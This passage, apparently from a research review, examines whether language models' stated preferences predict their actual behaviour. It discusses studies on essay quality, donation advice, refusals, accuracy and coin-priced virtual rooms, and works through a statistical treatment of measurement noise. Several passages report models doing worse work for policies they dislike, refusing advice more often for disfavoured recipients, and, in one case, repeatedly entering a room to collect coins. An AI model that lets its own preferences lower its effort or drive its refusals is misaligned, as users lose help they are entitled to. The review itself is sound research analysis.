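The effort instruction lengthened incident reports by 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than two. If the noise in the judgments is normally distributed, even the top of the interval, 53.6 per cent, corresponds to an effect only about an eighth as large as the effort instruction's. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

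A larger gap in utility did not clearly help either. The preferred side did best, at 57.3 per cent, in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires*, an online account of the study, this result came entirely from the policy domain, and the models seemed to be doing worse work for policies they disliked rather than better work for those they liked. The scales may therefore predict some reluctance, even if not extra effort.

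However, every control that raised quality was an instruction or a role, so Zhou and Ackerman never showed that a promised outcome of any kind could make these models write better. Their essay prompt also told the model to "focus solely on the essay topic", which could be read as an instruction to ignore the prize.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, compared several kinds of behaviour using the same options. They asked five unnamed models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, scored the recipients from these choices, and correlated the scores with the models' other answers and actions.

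| Measure | Rank correlation with the preference scores |
|---|---|
| Ranking the recipients directly | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advising a user which of two to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing 100,000 dollars among them | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to advise on a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy when correct answers would earn the recipient money | −0.24 to 0.64 |

The high figures for advice are unsurprising, because asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. Still, they matter in practice even if the model never works harder for any recipient, because a user who asks for advice receives the model's preference.

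A correlation alone does not show how large an effect is. In the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy on reading questions rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues could detect this difference because they asked 9,427 questions for each recipient. Two of the five models were slightly more accurate for preferred recipients, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect in any model, but they tested only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

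### Choosing a task and then doing it

The twenty models tested by Wang and colleagues had to carry out the tasks they chose. The researchers did not ask the models about the same tasks hypothetically, so the results cannot show how well stated preferences predict these choices. They did compare the choices with what models write when free to write anything. A labelling model classified 84 per cent of 400 such essays as "contemplative". The researchers used the same model to write questions that such essays could answer, then offered 20 of them alongside 180 real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the invented questions to all nine categories of real ones.

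The two measures agree, but the invented and real questions had different writers. This matters because models generally preferred well-written questions. Inventing questions in the same way from ordinary, assigned answers would show how much the writing matters. Free behaviour also changed with the setting. When the models had free time with a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical images, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

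Wang and colleagues report that the median correlation between models is 0.79 for preferences among kinds of question and 0.53 for preferences among sectors of paid work. These figures measure how similar the models' preferences are to each other, and they could be just as high if every model's choices contradicted its stated preferences.

Models still chose by position when they had to do the work. Between two equally attractive work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the one listed first by odds of 257 to 1. But most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative tasks of similar length, so they were also responding to the work itself. In the competition, the work was the same in both prompts and only the prize changed.

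### Coins and letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared stated interests with behaviour. They asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then wrote letters on each model's most frequent topics and put them in one room of a virtual building. The other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive requests and harsh criticism of the model. After touring all four rooms, the model could move freely and read letters.

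In some sessions, entering a room cost coins once the model had read four letters, 20 for the favourite room and 2 for the criticism room. In others, entry earned coins, 2 for the favourite room and 20 for the criticism room. The table gives the average share of letters from the favourite room over ten sessions. A model with no preference would average 25 per cent.

| Model | No coins | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
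|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, stated interests predicted what Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read, but not what Sonnet 3.7 read. Tagliabue and Dung report shares of letters rather than correlations across options, though they call the correlations between statements and behaviour reliable. They had no stated ranking of the other three rooms to compare with the models' visits.

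They also argue that a share near 25 per cent still suggests a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest. This is unconvincing because the models had no other use for the coins, and each entry fee covered any number of letters. Opus 4 started with 200 coins and had about 154 left on average in the eight sessions with a recorded balance.

The coins the models could earn were equally useless but changed their behaviour more. Sonnet 3.7 kept entering and leaving the criticism room and collected an average of 1,150 coins per session. Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 letters in the criticism room and 2.5 in its favourite room. Opus 4 still read slightly more in its favourite room, with an average of 3.6 letters there and 3.3 in the criticism room.

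### One score or two

A researcher who has both choices and acts can fit them together. In a one-score model, each option has a single score $u_i$, which determines the choices through the Bradley-Terry formula and also affects the quality of the work:

$$y_{ir} = c + b\,u_i + e_{ir}.$$

Here $y_{ir}$ is the quality of the $r$-th piece of work done for outcome $i$, $c$ is the model's usual quality, $b$ is the improvement that one unit of preference brings, and $e_{ir}$ is noise. A two-score model gives the acts a score of their own, $v_i$, and estimates its correlation $\rho$ with the first:

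$$y_{ir} = c + b\,v_i + e_{ir}, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(u,v) = \rho.$$

If $\rho$ is 1, the second score adds nothing. If it is well below 1, the model reliably does better work for some outcomes than others, but their order differs from the one it stated. If quality does not depend on the outcome, $b$ is zero and $\rho$ has no meaning, because there is no second order to correlate with the stated one.

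Zhou and Ackerman's main comparison cannot show whether models' effort follows a separate order or no order. If models worked harder for some outcomes than others, but in a pattern unrelated to their stated preferences, the top and bottom thirds would still win equally often. To find such an order, the researchers would need many entries for each outcome to check whether the same outcomes keep getting the best work.

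The equation for acts may also need more detail. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the good of the group. They jointly estimated how much each model valued its own payoff, others' payoffs, equality and the environment, how far ahead it planned, and how often it repeated its last move or acted at random. Without the planning estimate, a model that cares about others but ignores later rounds could look selfish in a game where the benefits of cooperation come late.

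Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict moves in the games, but models fitted to one game helped to predict moves in the others. This favours separate scores for the tests and the games, since behaviour is somewhat consistent across the games. However, the games resemble one another more than they resemble the tests, so part of that consistency could be a method effect.

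### How noise can hide a shared score

A low correlation between choices and acts may only mean that one of them is poorly measured. Suppose a single score drives both, with a variance of 1 across outcomes. The fitted utilities add noise with a variance of 1/9, so their reliability, the share of their variance that is not noise, is 0.9. The quality of a single essay depends on much else and adds noise with a variance of 9, so its reliability is 0.1. The two measures have a covariance of 1 and variances of 10/9 and 10. Their correlation is therefore

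$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10/9 \times 10}} = 0.3,$$

although the same score lies behind both. In general, with reliabilities $R_u$ and $R_v$ and independent noise,

$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{R_u R_v}.$$

Averaging several essays per outcome reduces the noise:

| Essays per outcome | Reliability of quality | Observed correlation if $\rho = 1$ | Observed correlation if $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
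| 9 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 81 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

An observed correlation of about 0.3 could thus arise because one score underlies both measures but each outcome has only a single essay, or because two largely separate scores are measured very precisely. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_u R_v}$ recovers $\rho$ only if the reliabilities are right. If a researcher observes 0.3 and assumes the essays have a reliability of 0.5 when it is really 0.1, they will estimate $\rho$ as 0.45 instead of 1.

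The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 30 outcomes, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.07 to 0.60. Dividing by 0.3 widens this to about −0.2 to 2.0, which includes every possible positive correlation. More essays would help reduce this uncertainty, but a better formula would not.

The reliability estimate also has to include every source of error that matters. Tagliabue and Dung gave Sonnet 4 a wellbeing questionnaire 20 times with one prompt, and its total score averaged 170 with a standard deviation of about 4. When they put an unrelated dialogue before each question, the average rose to 202. Repeating only the original prompt would have made the score seem very stable. Zhou and Ackerman collected their forced choices at a temperature of zero, where repeating a prompt should give nearly the same answer every time, so simple repeats would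 overstate reliability there too.

In the donation study, the correlation of about 0.91 between the two stated measures roughly estimates the reliability of each. The correlations with advice are even higher, so one score is enough for both stated preferences and advice. Whether it is enough for refusals is less clear, because that depends on how reliable the refusal counts are. Corrected for unreliability, the lowest correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.63 if the counts have a reliability of 0.91, and to 0.85 if their reliability is 0.5.

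Noise is a poor explanation for the writing competition's result. Single essays are noisy, but the pooled comparison averages over thousands of them, and the same kind of judging easily detected the effect of the effort instruction.

### Why choices and effort come apart

If models worked for values other than the ones they state, they should reliably do better work for some outcomes than for others, and that ranking should differ from their stated one. The games that Abels and colleagues studied come closest to showing this. The writing competition offers little support, because only harmful outcomes clearly changed the quality of the work, and the models would presumably reject those outcomes in a forced choice too.

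The stated answers may instead describe a character that the model plays. The predictor in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tracked a model's preferences as they changed with its persona. According to a summary from MATS, an AI alignment research programme, a predictor trained on the ordinary assistant can also steer the choices of an evil persona with opposed preferences. So a fitted scale may well describe the preferences of whichever character is answering. But this does not explain the gap by itself, since the same character presumably writes the essay, and the "world-class" cue shows that a role can affect quality. Researchers could give a model a persona devoted to pandas, fit that persona's scale, and test whether it writes better essays when pandas benefit.

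The instructions models receive explain more of the evidence. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness pushes models to do well whoever benefits. On standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, *Do LLMs Have Desires* reports that even a strong exhortation did not raise scores, so the models may already have been at the limit of their ability. Such a limit cannot explain the null result in the writing tasks, where exhortation did help. Both prompts in those tasks asked for an equally good essay, so a model that simply follows the request has no reason to write one better than the other. Preferences would then matter mainly where the user leaves something open, such as which charity to recommend or which room to enter. Most of the results fit this pattern, though the studies also used different models and options. A direct test would let the model decide how many entries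 to write for each outcome.

The models may also not have treated the prize as real. Their only evidence that a sponsor existed was a sentence in a prompt. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that across six tasks, incentives described in words seemed to have no effect unless they were built into the task's rewards. The coins fit this finding, because the virtual building credited them each time a model entered a room.

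*Do LLMs Have Desires* answers this objection by pointing out that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed doubt, and that harmful outcomes did change the quality of their work in the same kind of prompt. Neither point rules out disbelief, because a model can ignore a promise without expressing doubt about it, and it may do poor work for a sponsor of biological weapons whether or not it believes the sponsor exists. Researchers could make the incentive real by donating money after each win and showing the model a running total over many rounds. If the models still did no better work for their preferred causes, disbelief would be a much less plausible explanation.
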